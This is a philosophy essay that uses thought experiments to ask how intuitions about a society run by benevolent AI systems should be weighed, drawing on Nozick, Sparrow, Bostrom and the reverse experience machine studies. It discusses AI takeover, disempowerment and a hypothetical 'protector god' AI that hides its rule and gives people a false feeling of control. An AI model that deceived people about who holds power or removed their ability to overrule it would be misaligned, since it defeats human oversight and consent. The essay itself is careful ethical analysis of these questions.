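# Judging societies in which AI manages human welfare: testing intuitions about radically different futures

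## What an intuition about an AI-managed society is meant to show

An AI-managed society is an imagined society in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems make the main decisions affecting human welfare and, by stipulation, make them well. Many people dislike the idea, even after hearing that everyone in such a society is healthy and content. Some of them conclude that health and contentment cannot be all that matters in a life. Others reply that people dislike most unfamiliar arrangements, and that their dislike is not evidence about value. The two groups disagree about how much weight to give an intuition, meaning a judgment about a case that seems right to someone who has not inferred it from a theory. Philosophers have long tested their theories against intuitions about invented cases, a practice that Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) discuss in *Experimental Philosophy* as the "method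 of cases".

### One case, four questions

Suppose AI systems run the institutions of a large country. They match adults to jobs, decide who gets which medical treatment, assign housing, and introduce people to likely friends and partners. The residents live longer than people do now, fall ill less often, and are happier. Nobody deceives them about how this works. But no voter, official or engineer can overrule the systems, and the residents have no procedure for taking back control of these decisions.

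A reader who says "I would not want that" could be answering any of four questions: whether she would choose to live there, whether life there is good for the people who live it, whether the arrangement is just, and whether she believes it would work. She could answer yes to some of these and no to others.

People's choices are an unreliable guide to what is good for them, because they want many things besides their own welfare. In *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-Being*, Kawall (1999) imagined offering someone an extremely happy and productive life, which would also bring more happiness to others, on condition that they leave home, family and friends for good. Kawall supposed that most people would refuse. Their refusal would reflect their existing commitments and would not settle whether the offered life was better. A reader who declines to move to the AI-managed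 society may likewise be expressing only existing commitments.

Justice is a separate matter from welfare. Philosophers call what is good for a person "prudential value" and distinguish it from moral value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so someone can hold a highly elitist view of which lives are best and still forbid all paternalistic interference with how people live. A critic can likewise grant that the systems improve the residents' lives but object that nothing should hold such power over them. Political philosophers discuss this objection under the name of domination. Whether the arrangement would work is also a separate question. A reader who expects the systems to fail is making a prediction, which may be a good one, about a different society from the one described.

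Even an answer strictly about welfare can be ambiguous. Hawkins (2016) points out in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* that saying a life is not the best possible is very different from calling it bad. A reader might think that the residents lack something important and still rank their lives above most lives today.

### What theories of well-being imply about the case

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. The residents, being happier, therefore have better lives than people have now, and their inability to overrule the systems harms them only if it makes them feel worse. According to desire theories, well-being depends on whether people get what they want. Lacking a say in how their country works therefore harms residents who want one,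 however good their housing, but not those who have never wanted one. Objective-list theories count certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, as good for people independently of pleasure and desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that autonomy, meaning the informed and reflective living of one's own life, can go on such a list. If it does, the residents may well lack something good in itself, but the list alone does not determine whether that loss outweighs the gains in health and company.

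Desire theories need refining before they can be used to judge such a society. The same entry describes an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest age. He is offered work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery, but he stays because he has no conception of either life. His life might still have gone better outside. Some theorists therefore hold that the best life is the one a person would desire if fully informed. Someone born into the AI-managed society may similarly have no conception of self-government, and a reader who has never lived under such systems may have no conception of life under them.

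### Nozick's experience machine

The thought experiment behind most of this debate is about one person's choice, with no government involved. In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate a person's brain so that she would think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While in the tank, she would believe that everything was really happening. Nozick asked whether the reader would plug in for life.

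He thought not, for three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has spent years in the tank is "an indeterminate blob". And the machine limits them to a reality no deeper than what human beings can construct. Nozick then imagined further devices to supply what was missing, including a "transformation machine", which would turn users into whatever sort of person they wished to be, and a "result machine", which would produce in the world any result they would have produced. He found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines.

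That last complaint best fits the AI-managed society. The residents have real homes and real friends, so objections about illusion do not apply. The AI systems are much more like the result machine than the tank, because they bring about good outcomes in the actual world and the residents' decisions contribute little to those outcomes.

Nozick revised the case in *The Examined Life* (1989). Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy now provide the machines to everybody, so no one has to stay outside to help others. The new version also drops the two-yearly breaks, which had been a distraction because some readers disliked the prospect of coming out. Nozick also stated the question more exactly, asking whether plugging in "would constitute the very best life, or tie for being best", rather than whether it is preferable to a life of torture. The purpose was to isolate whether anything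 matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside. He cautioned readers inclined to accept the offer to notice whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether they overrode it only because they already held that experiences are all that could matter.

### The form of the argument

If Nozick's argument works, it works against hedonism and every other theory on which only mental states have value in themselves for a person's welfare. Hawkins calls any such theory "experientialism". But philosophers have stated the argument in several ways, and the simplest versions are the weakest.

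One simple version of the argument is that if hedonism were true, the vast majority of reasonable people would connect to the machine, and since they would not, hedonism is false. The logic is valid, but there is little reason to accept the first premise. Hedonism is a theory of what is good for people and does not predict that they will choose it. Hawkins says that she would refuse the machine because she would never learn what became of the people she loves, and that she would want to know this whether or not knowing was good for her. A critic of hedonism cannot simply set such motives aside, because separating self-interested desires from the rest requires a theory of well-being, which is the point in dispute.

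Another version moves directly from the claim that most reasonable people value reality to the claim that reality is valuable. Lorenzo Buscicchi, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Experience Machine*, rejects this as invalid because the fact that people value something does not entail that they ought to value it.

A more careful version treats people's refusal as an observation in need of explaining. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), drawing on earlier work by Weijers and Vanessa Schouten, set it out in roughly these steps:

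1. Life in the machine would feel much better from the inside than life in reality.
2. The vast majority of reasonable people, told to ignore their responsibilities to others, still report preferring reality.
3. The best explanation of that preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of reality mattering to them in this way is that reality is good for people in itself.
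5. If hedonism is true, only pleasure and pain are good or bad for people in themselves. So it is rational to believe that hedonism is false.

Steps 3 and 4 are inferences to the best explanation, so each is only as strong as its hypothesis's advantage over the alternatives. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 in 100 people would refuse the machine if reality mattered to them for its own sake, and that 80 in 100 would refuse out of attachment to their present situation even if it did not. A refusal is then only 90/80, or 1.125, times as likely on the first hypothesis as on the second, and it should barely change anyone's mind. A critic who offers such a rival explanation shows that the refusals are weak evidence, not that reality is worthless or that hedonism is true. Buscicchi's article sets a stricter standard, on which an observation is good evidence for a hypothesis only when no other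 hypothesis is consistent with it. Hardly any observation in any field would meet that standard, and the argument does not require one that does.

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, instead reads Nozick's argument as a short deduction: plugging in would not be best for a person; hedonism entails that it would be; so hedonism is false. On this reading, asking readers what they would choose only helps them see that the first premise is true, so a bias in their choices does not damage the argument. Bramble is right that explaining a choice does not refute an argument in which the choice is not a premise. But the only support for the first premise is that it seems true, and he accepts that critics may try to explain why it does. Fear or strangeness could affect a judgment about welfare just as it affects a choice. The deductive form therefore does not avoid the dispute over the best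 explanation, which now concerns why the first premise seems true. Bramble fairly asks such critics to explain how a fear or desire turns into a judgment about what is good for people in general, and to say which intuitions about well-being would survive the same treatment, since every theory of well-being has to rely on some.

Another remedy is to remove the choice and ask only whether one life went better than another. Hawkins, adapting a case from Roger Crisp, describes twins: Molly lives a splendid life in the real world, while Polly has exactly the same experiences in a machine from birth and never finds out. Weijers and Nicholls object that Molly gives up nothing for her contact with reality, so anyone less than completely certain of hedonism should favour her life to be safe. The preference therefore reveals very little about how much reality is worth. To reveal more, a case has to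 make people give up some of one good to get more of the other. The AI-managed society described above does this, because its residents are healthier and happier than people who govern themselves now.

### Status quo bias and imaginative resistance

Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for an option because it is the present state of affairs. Common examples are voting for the incumbent and keeping an old car. People often have good reasons to keep what they have, as Kawall's imagined refusers do, and in those cases the preference is not a bias. Humans still hold final authority over institutions today, so status quo bias and a considered belief in the value of human authority would both lead readers to favour keeping it. Their answer alone is not enough to tell which of the two produced it. Experimenters have tried to separate bias from considered belief in Nozick's case by asking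 people to imagine that they are already in the machine, and many of the answers change.

Imaginative resistance is the failure to accept what a thought experiment stipulates, such as that Nozick's experience machine never breaks. Philosophers are prone to it too. Buscicchi's article accuses Bramble of it for arguing that the machine could not supply the pleasures of love and friendship because AI was too primitive to imitate speech, faces and gestures, although Nozick had stipulated that it could supply them. Readers also add details that the thought experiment does not contain. Buscicchi suggests that the film *The Matrix*, in which machines have defeated and enslaved humanity, may affect how people respond to Nozick's friendly aliens. The film is at least as likely to come to mind when the managers are AI systems.

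Not every complaint about machines should be dismissed this way, though. Weijers classed some experimental participants' remark that the experience machine was unnatural as a failure of imagination. Buscicchi objects that artificiality was among Nozick's own reasons for refusing the machine. Someone who says that AI systems should not arrange people's friendships may have misunderstood the case, but she may also have understood it and be stating what she thinks is wrong with it.

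### Two doubts about such judgments

Status quo bias and imaginative resistance are both reasons to suspect distortion, meaning that the reader could judge the case well but something in its presentation interferes. Framing effects are a familiar example. Sytsma and colleagues cite work by Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe, who asked people about moral responsibility in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens. Participants tended to hold a person responsible when the question described a concrete act, and tended not to when it was abstract. Distortion can affect a person's gut reaction, the reasons she later finds for it, or the answer she gives on a survey. A researcher can investigate it by changing the wording or the starting point and seeing whether the judgment holds.

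The other doubt is that people formed their habits of judgment in societies run by people, and those habits may be no guide to a society that works on different principles. Buscicchi's article raises the possibility that people lack the capacity to judge outlandish cases properly, and adds that the force of a thought experiment probably depends on time and place. Rewording the case cannot settle this doubt. People might give the same verdict on every version, with no trace of bias, and the verdict might still be worthless because their judgment is unreliable for cases so far from their experience. Nozick, by contrast, thought that checking a theory's consequences in extreme cases was one way to find out whether the theory was inadequate.

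If nobody can judge a society so unlike the present one, a favourable reaction to it is no better as evidence than an unfavourable one.

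## Imagined AI-managed societies and the objections they raise

Writers have imagined societies run by machines for more than a century, and in most of the famous ones the residents lose several things at once. A reader who recoils could be reacting to any of those losses. Anyone using such a case as evidence about value therefore has to know what the residents lost and what they kept.

### From Forster's Machine to a solved world

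In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), almost everyone lives alone in an underground room, where a worldwide Machine delivers food, medicine, music and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti, the main character, knows several thousand people but meets almost none of them. She lectures to an audience that watches from other rooms, and her son Kuno lives on the far side of the earth. People no longer touch one another. When Vashti says she is unwell, an apparatus drops from the ceiling and treats her, but she cannot change the size of her bed, which she dislikes, because every bed in the world is the same size. She mostly accepts this life and is terrified of direct experience. Kuno hates it, and complains that people created the Machine to do their will, but "we cannot make it do our will now".

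The story is a poor test of whether such a life is bad. The narrator introduces Vashti as a "swaddled lump of flesh" with a face "as white as a fungus", so the reader feels disgust before learning how she lives. The Machine eventually breaks down and the people who depend on it die, which is a practical reason to reject the arrangement. Kuno objects to the loss of touch and the damage to relationships as well as the loss of control. Someone who hated the underground rooms might have no objection to a Machine that ran pleasant towns.

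In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), human World Controllers govern, not a machine. Hatcheries grow people in bottles to fill fixed castes, and conditioning makes the members of each caste like their work. A drug called soma relieves most of the remaining unhappiness. Nobody has parents or a lasting partner, and the Controllers suppress science and literature that might unsettle people. This is the clearest case of altered desires, since the residents get nearly everything they want because the state has shaped their wants. A simple desire theory therefore has to rate their lives highly, unless it adds a condition about where the desires came from.

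The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0*, and invited the public to choose among them in his *Superintelligence survey* (2017). Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarizes them for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found. Three are close to the AI-managed society:

- **Benevolent dictator:** everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing.
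- **Protector god:** an AI maximizes human happiness, but it intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists.
- **Zookeeper:** an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would live for in a "solved world", where technology is about as advanced as it can get and society has solved its political problems. Bostrom describes two degrees of human redundancy. In "shallow redundancy", machines do the paid work, and people fill their time with hobbies, exercise and raising children. In "deep redundancy", even those activities lose their practical point, because a pill would keep people fit and a machine would raise their children better than they could. He thinks a good deal of value could survive even then. People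 could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could set themselves goals, as players do in a game, and their ties to other people would create tasks that no machine can perform, such as writing a song for a friend who wants it to come from them.

Purpose and control are separate issues in Bostrom's case. People could lose every practical reason for effort even if a human parliament kept full authority over the machines, and they could still do demanding work that mattered if they lost all authority.

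### What each case takes away

The table compares these cases with Nozick's experience machine and the AI-managed country described at the start. "Open" means the description does not settle the matter.

| Case | Contact with reality | Real relationships | Achievement | Power to refuse | Power to reverse the arrangement | Altered desires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience machine (1974 version) | No | No | No | Yes, before entering | Possibly, during the breaks | No |
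| Forster's Machine | Very little | Almost entirely through screens | Lectures and "ideas" | No | No | Yes, through upbringing |
| *Brave New World* | Yes, dulled by soma | No families or lasting partners | Restricted | Exile for a few | Only for the Controllers | Yes, by design |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | Open | Limited by strict rules | Open | Open |
| Protector god | Yes, except about who is in charge | Yes | Open | No, because the AI hides | No | Open |
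| Zookeeper | Yes | Open | Open | No | No | No, the people resent their lives |
| *Deep Utopia* | Yes | Yes | Possible, but with little practical need | Open | Open | Available by choice |
| AI-managed society | Yes | Yes | Open | Open | No | Open |

Residents of the AI-managed society keep the real world and one another but lose control over how their country works. This is nearly the reverse of Nozick's experience machine, whose user loses the world and everyone in it but keeps a fair amount of control because she picks her own experiences. Evidence that people refuse to give up reality therefore does not show whether they would accept AI management. Someone could consistently reject the machine and welcome the AI managers, or the other way round.

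The description does not say whether a resident may turn down the job, home or friend that the systems choose for her. This matters a great deal because readers who assume different answers are judging different societies. If she has to accept, she is living under orders. If she can refuse, the systems are making offers, much as an employment agency does, and her daily life could contain more real choice than most lives do now.

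A clean comparison needs two cases that differ in only one respect, and these cases rarely do. The benevolent dictator and the protector god come closest. An AI holds power in both, but only the dictator's subjects all know it. Shortform's *The Positive Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans*, a commercial summary of Tegmark's book, suggests that the protector god would hide because people who knew a computer could give them anything might find their lives meaningless. But the protector god would then be giving people the feeling of control without actual control, which is Nozick's objection to the tank applied to a single good. If hiding does make people happier, a hedonist should say that they are better off under the protector god. Someone who prefers the open dictator presumably thinks that it is bad for people to be wrong about who is in charge, or that deceiving them is wrong regardless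 of how it affects their welfare.

### Sparrow's argument from domination

The cases so far do not explain what would be wrong with losing control to managers who never misuse it. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) offers an explanation drawn from the political philosopher Philip Pettit's "republican" theory, under which a person is free only if nobody dominates her. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices open to the other. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of the people it affects, as they themselves judge those interests. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could give one tomorrow. The rival view, which philosophers call negative liberty, is that people are free as long as nobody actually stops them from doing what they want.

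Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply to Sparrow, sets his argument out as a series of premises. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence, meaning a benevolent system far more intelligent than humans in almost every domain, would have that capacity.
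5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Premises 2 and 3 depend on Pettit's account of freedom, and a defender of negative liberty will reject them. Sparrow spends most of his effort on premise 4, because an AI's friendliness might seem to make its power harmless. He argues that an AI that interfered only when this served people's interests would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. The AI might instead ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions, as an executive carries out the will of a legislature. Sparrow grants that AI can often be useful in this way, but he holds that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that the powerful have to convince citizens and face a check if they fail. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that people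 could not overthrow a superintelligent AI.

A designer might also try to guarantee that the AI never turned against people. Sparrow replies that an AI that never wanted to harm people would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it did want to. In his view, people would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a system with them would count as a genuine agent. He adds that making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of people's interests. The doubt about agency is weak because, as Luck points out, most people are incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less genuine agents.

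Sparrow admits that a supremely powerful AI that is guaranteed to behave well pushes republican intuitions to their limits. The AI-managed society comes close to that case, because its systems are stipulated to make good decisions. But the society would meet Pettit's conditions for domination even without a superintelligence, because the systems can interfere in people's choices about work and medical treatment, and the residents have no procedure for stopping them.

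### Consent, contestation and exit

If the residents voted to install the AI managers, the managers might be like the basketball coach in an example that Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows from the philosopher Amy Allen. The coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them, so Bales reserves the word "domination" for illegitimate power over others, while staying mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate.

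The comparison holds only while consent lasts. A player who loses faith in the coach can stop turning up, but the residents cannot withdraw their agreement, and those born after the vote never gave any. The vote may still matter, since people who chose an arrangement have less to complain about than people who had it forced on them. But afterwards the systems have as much power over the residents as they would have had without a vote.

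A better answer to Sparrow is Pettit's own point that a decision need not be arbitrary if people can "more or less effectively contest" it. A right of appeal could therefore reduce or remove domination, provided that appeals can succeed against the wishes of the AI systems. If another AI system hears the appeals and the residents have no power over that one either, they are in no better position. Bales suggests that AI systems might build institutions that limit one another's power over humans. That could make people safer, but a definition that Luck quotes from the theorists Arnold and Harris requires the limits on power to give the people subject to it some control.

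A human appeal court with the power to overrule the systems would satisfy most republicans, but it would also turn the AI-managed society into a different one. The court might make life worse in some respects, because its judges will sometimes overrule good decisions. A reader who wants the court anyway can ask how much health and happiness she would give up for it.

A right to leave helps in a similar way. An employee with other offers has less to fear from her boss, and a resident who could move to a country run by people would have less to fear from the AI managers. How much the right helps depends on how hard it is to leave and who can prevent it. In "The Machine Stops", Kuno needs a respirator to survive on the surface. In *Brave New World*, a Controller sends two misfits to an island but refuses to let John, an outsider, go with them, because he wants to continue an experiment. If a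 ruler can stop people from leaving at will, they leave only with the ruler's permission, and a superintelligence could presumably stop anyone. Even a secure right to leave gives no say to people who stay, for example, because their families or doctors are there.

### Whether unused power is bad in itself

A critic can accept that the managers dominate the residents but deny that this matters. People in someone else's power usually suffer for it. They flatter, worry, and find it hard to make plans. Sparrow describes all these effects, and expects people to work to please a superintelligence as dogs and cats do their owners. He also says that anyone who has been at the mercy of another person's whims, as many women and employees have, will recognise the problem. But those people remember power that someone misused or easily might have misused. If the managers never misuse theirs, and the residents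 know this and feel no fear, the critic sees nothing left to object to.

Sparrow thinks there is still something left to object to, because the relation between the parties is itself the wrong. The protector god is an imperfect test of this view. People do not flatter or fear an AI that they do not believe in, but a reader could still be objecting to the deception. The AI-managed society is a better test, because the residents know who is in charge and are happy. A reader who still objects may have noticed a wrong that does not depend on effects. Or she may be applying a rule of thumb, "never trust anyone with that much power", that has served people well under human rulers but has no use where the managers cannot go wrong. We cannot tell from her objection alone which explanation is right.

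Luck argues instead that domination does reduce people's freedom but may be worth accepting. He observes that Sparrow's reasoning applies equally well to God, who would have more power over people than any AI and whom nobody could remove. Anyone who hopes that God exists must therefore reject one of the premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the first. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilization that might threaten its comforts, and argues that an AI able to step in would be better than one that could not. If so, people should want only "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have while leaving room for interference when it is right. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would sacrifice adequate care and intimacy.

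The alien example supports a power to stop people from committing an atrocity against others. An AI-managed society also requires a power to choose people's housing for their own good, which the example does not support. Parents have that kind of power over their children, but children grow up, and Luck declines to argue that adults are to an AI what children are to parents. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. Both therefore accept that other goods can sometimes outweigh freedom from domination, but they disagree about how much that freedom is worth, and neither offers a way to measure it.

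Even a hedonist about well-being could accept Sparrow's argument, because it concerns people's freedom and status and not how well their lives go.

### Autonomy as a part of welfare

Critics who consider autonomy part of welfare would say that the AI-managed society may not offer high welfare, however healthy and happy its residents are.

In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) builds this idea into economic theory. The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics states that, under certain conditions, competitive markets reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. The usual version measures welfare by the goods people consume. Perrier writes a person's welfare as W(x, r, s), where x stands for her goods, r for her autonomy rights, and s for the institutions that govern things like delegation and manipulation. The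 standard proof still works if r and s are priced or held fixed.

Perrier gives two reasons for including autonomy. First, the benefit a person gets from something depends on whether she chose it freely, so satisfying a desire that someone else induced is not equivalent to satisfying one she formed herself. Second, people value autonomy for its own sake. These reasons can lead to different verdicts on the AI-managed society. Suppose, with invented figures, that health, company and other goods contribute 60 to a person's welfare today and would contribute 90 in the AI-managed society. If autonomy is one more good, worth 20 today and nothing there, the residents are still better off, by 90 to 80. If a lack of autonomy instead halves the value of everything else, the residents' total falls to 45, against 60 today. A critic who says autonomy is part of welfare must therefore also show how it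 affects the total before concluding that the residents are worse off.

The claim that autonomy has value in itself comes from older work on freedom of choice and on capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. Perrier's theorem does not establish this claim. It compares outcomes within one set of institutions, holding s fixed, so it does not rank a society whose members can overrule the AI systems against one whose members cannot. Perrier also cites people's preference for autonomy, which is weaker support because a preference can come from habit or bias.

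Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, starts from AI design and asks whether a system that correctly pursued human welfare would for that reason preserve people's power to overrule it. The answer depends on the theory of welfare. On a hedonist account, an override that existed on paper but could never take effect would not reduce people's welfare, as long as they felt no worse. Informed-desire accounts treat having unmanipulated desires as part of welfare, so manipulating the people who hold the override would harm them. But those people might be a handful of officials among millions, and their loss would barely affect the population's total welfare. The loss is much larger on capability accounts. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes control over one's environment, which everybody loses when nobody can hold the system to account. On non-domination accounts, too,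 everyone under the system suffers the loss.

Clark's comparison suggests that the phrase "the systems make these decisions well" is ambiguous. A hedonist and a follower of Nussbaum could both accept it while imagining very different institutions. It is safer to describe the residents' health, lifespans and feelings, and let readers decide how good those lives are.

Personal autonomy and a share in collective control are also different goods. A resident who chose her own work, friends and beliefs might be as autonomous as most people alive today, even if nobody could vote the AI systems out. A citizen of a democracy may have very little autonomy if she is poor or ill, and her single vote almost never decides an election. Critics who appeal to autonomy should therefore say which personal decisions the systems take over, and those who appeal to self-government have to explain how it benefits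 someone whose influence on it is tiny.

### Doubts about whether welfare would last

Other writers worry about losing human control mainly because they expect people to suffer without it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence through ordinary competition, without any AI system seizing power. They say economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. If AI systems replaced most workers, people would lose their main source of income, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent their citizens. Firms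 that kept humans in charge would lose ground to firms that did not. Companies could then use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make the process harder to stop.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes for the economy. In the more extreme one, "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. This prediction about welfare is more relevant to real proposals for AI management than to a thought experiment in which the arrangement is stipulated to work.

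In "relative disempowerment", people keep their wealth and may even grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues say this would be an enormous loss of human potential even if quality of life never fell below its current level, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards ends of its choosing. They do not argue for this value claim at length. They could mean that people would have used the resources to make their lives better still, in which case the loss is again one of welfare, or that it is good in itself for humanity to choose its own direction.

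Bales calls the loss of people's capacity to build flourishing lives "incapacitation" and humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilization "disenfranchisement". The AI-managed society involves disenfranchisement but little or no incapacitation. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this combination would be stable.

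## Experiments that reverse the experience machine choice

Someone who refuses to enter Nozick's machine may care about reality, or she may only want to keep the life she has. An experimenter can try to separate these motives by telling her that she is already in the machine. She then has a reason to leave if she cares about reality, but a reason to stay if she only wants to keep her present life.

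Adam Kolber proposed reversing the choice in 1994, in what Buscicchi calls the "reverse experience machine", and Joshua Greene suggested it independently. According to *Reversal test*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, both suspected that most people would refuse to plug in but would also refuse to unplug if they were already connected. Kolber saw no reason to give more weight to the preferences of people who happen to be outside the machine. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord later used comparisons of this kind to build a general argument about status quo bias.

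Research on more ordinary choices made the suspicion plausible. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes studies in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey, and only about 10 percent accepted a free swap. In a study of electricity customers, some had reliable but expensive service and others had cheaper service with more power cuts. About 60 percent of each group preferred the service they already had, and only 6 percent of each wanted the other group's. However, leaving one's whole life behind is a far bigger decision than swapping a mug, and people may have better reasons to hesitate over it.

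### De Brigard's reversed scenarios

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested the reversed choice on undergraduates, with about 24 in each group. They imagined a man coming to the door and telling them that their whole life so far had been a computer program designed to give them pleasure. According to the text quoted in a student's blog post, *a response to experience machine* (2022), even the unpleasant parts, such as queueing for concert tickets, were there to make some later pleasure greater. The man apologised, because someone else should have been in the machine. Participants could return to their real life, or stay and forget the conversation.

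The groups differed in what they learned about their real life:

| Description of real life | Stayed in the machine | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 54% |
| Not at all like the life they had known | 59% | 41% |
| Prisoner in a maximum security prison | 87% | 13% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

Most of these figures appear in a report by The Chronicle of Higher Education. The 59 percent comes from *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013). Weijers does not state which answer it refers to, but he expects it to be higher when a scenario emphasizes starting a new life more, so it must be the share who stayed.

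Writers often quote only the 13 percent. Buscicchi's article, for example, reports that the share choosing reality dropped to 13 percent when people imagined they were already in the machine, but does not mention the prison. This makes the effect of reversal look much larger than it was. Someone who cares a great deal about reality could still prefer a pleasant illusion to a maximum security prison. The group told nothing about their real life is a fairer comparison, and 54 percent of them chose reality.

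De Brigard did not test Nozick's original scenario, so his study does not show how many of his students would have refused to plug in. Weijers later found that 66 of 79 students in New Zealand, or 84 percent, preferred reality in Nozick's version. The drop from 84 to 54 percent is large, but the two studies used different students and different wording.

The Monaco result is the best evidence for De Brigard's explanation that people are averse to abandoning the life they have been experiencing, whether virtual or real. Half of these participants stayed, even though leaving would have given them both reality and great wealth. Caring about reality cannot explain that choice, and a desire for pleasure could explain it only if they doubted that the artist's life would be happier. They might reasonably have doubted this, since, as Weijers notes, people who win a lot of money tend to get used to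 it.

Only the prison group clearly differs from the others. With groups this small, the remaining differences are hard to interpret. The 54 percent and the 50 percent represent 13 and 12 students, so the group told nothing and the group offered Monaco differ by one student. If 13 of 24 students choose reality, the true share among similar students could plausibly be from about 35 to 72 percent. Accounts of the sample also conflict. The Chronicle reports that the students had no previous exposure to philosophy, whereas Buscicchi describes them as philosophy students.

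Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that reversing the scenario makes the machine the status quo, so any status quo bias favours staying in it. Yet about half of the students who knew nothing about their real life chose to leave. Attachment to their present life cannot explain that choice. Caring about reality could explain it, as could curiosity or feeling bad about taking someone else's place. De Brigard concluded that it would be wrong to treat people's reaction to Nozick's case as evidence that they value being in touch with reality. His results justify the weaker conclusion that the reaction is poor evidence, because attachment to one's present life may account for much of it.

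*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion to the possible explanations. This is a good addition, because leaving for a life that nobody has described is a gamble, and caution about it need not be a bias. De Brigard also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. But Second Life users can log off, and the other users they meet are real people. Their experience shows that some virtual activities are worthwhile, which Nozick could accept.

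### Keeping a life or keeping the people in it

A person who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everyone she has ever known. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that this loss, rather than status quo bias, could explain why so many people stay. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) summarizes Smith's argument as the claim that people rationally prefer to keep things of value, such as particular people and places. This preference would explain the Monaco result, because even a rich artist would miss her old friends.

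Smith ran his own surveys with a more varied group of people from two countries. In one scenario, participants who returned to reality would have to start a new life, and 71 percent apparently chose to stay in the machine. In another, reality would contain recreations of the same people and surroundings, so participants would lose nothing by leaving. Weijers accepts that Smith's results show that losing relationships may make status quo bias look considerably stronger than it is, but he thinks some bias remains.

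Weijers's own reversed case has the same difficulty. In the "Trip to Reality", from *Intuitive Biases*, a philosopher at a conference learns that she has been living in a machine and takes a pill that returns her to reality. Life there is similar but a little duller. Nearly all her friends and family are in machines of their own or do not exist, and her father is not the man she knows as Dad. Weijers reports that far more people choose the machine in this case than in Nozick's. But he changed both the starting point and who would be with her in reality, so the difference does not show how much the starting point mattered.

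But Smith's explanation also has a problem in that the friends whom the participants want to keep are part of a computer program. A person who stays in the machine to be with her sister does not keep a real relationship, because the sister does not exist. She may not have realized this. Or she may want the experience of having her sister around even though she knows it is an illusion, in which case her reason for staying would support Nozick's opponents.

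In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) reports two surveys meant to find out how much relationships matter. He presented them at a workshop, not in a peer-reviewed article. The participants were Americans paid to take the surveys on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small online tasks. In the basic version, participants imagine that it is 2062 and they can take a permanent place in a machine that offers vastly more enjoyable experiences and no health problems. They would meet no real people there, only enhanced versions of their favourite ones. Of 140 participants, 42 percent said that accepting would be the best thing to do for themselves.

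Another 101 participants read the same text with an added paragraph, in which all their family and friends had entered machines of their own. The participants would therefore have no contact with them whether they accepted or not. Of this group, 68 percent accepted. If the added paragraph had no effect, a difference this large would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments.

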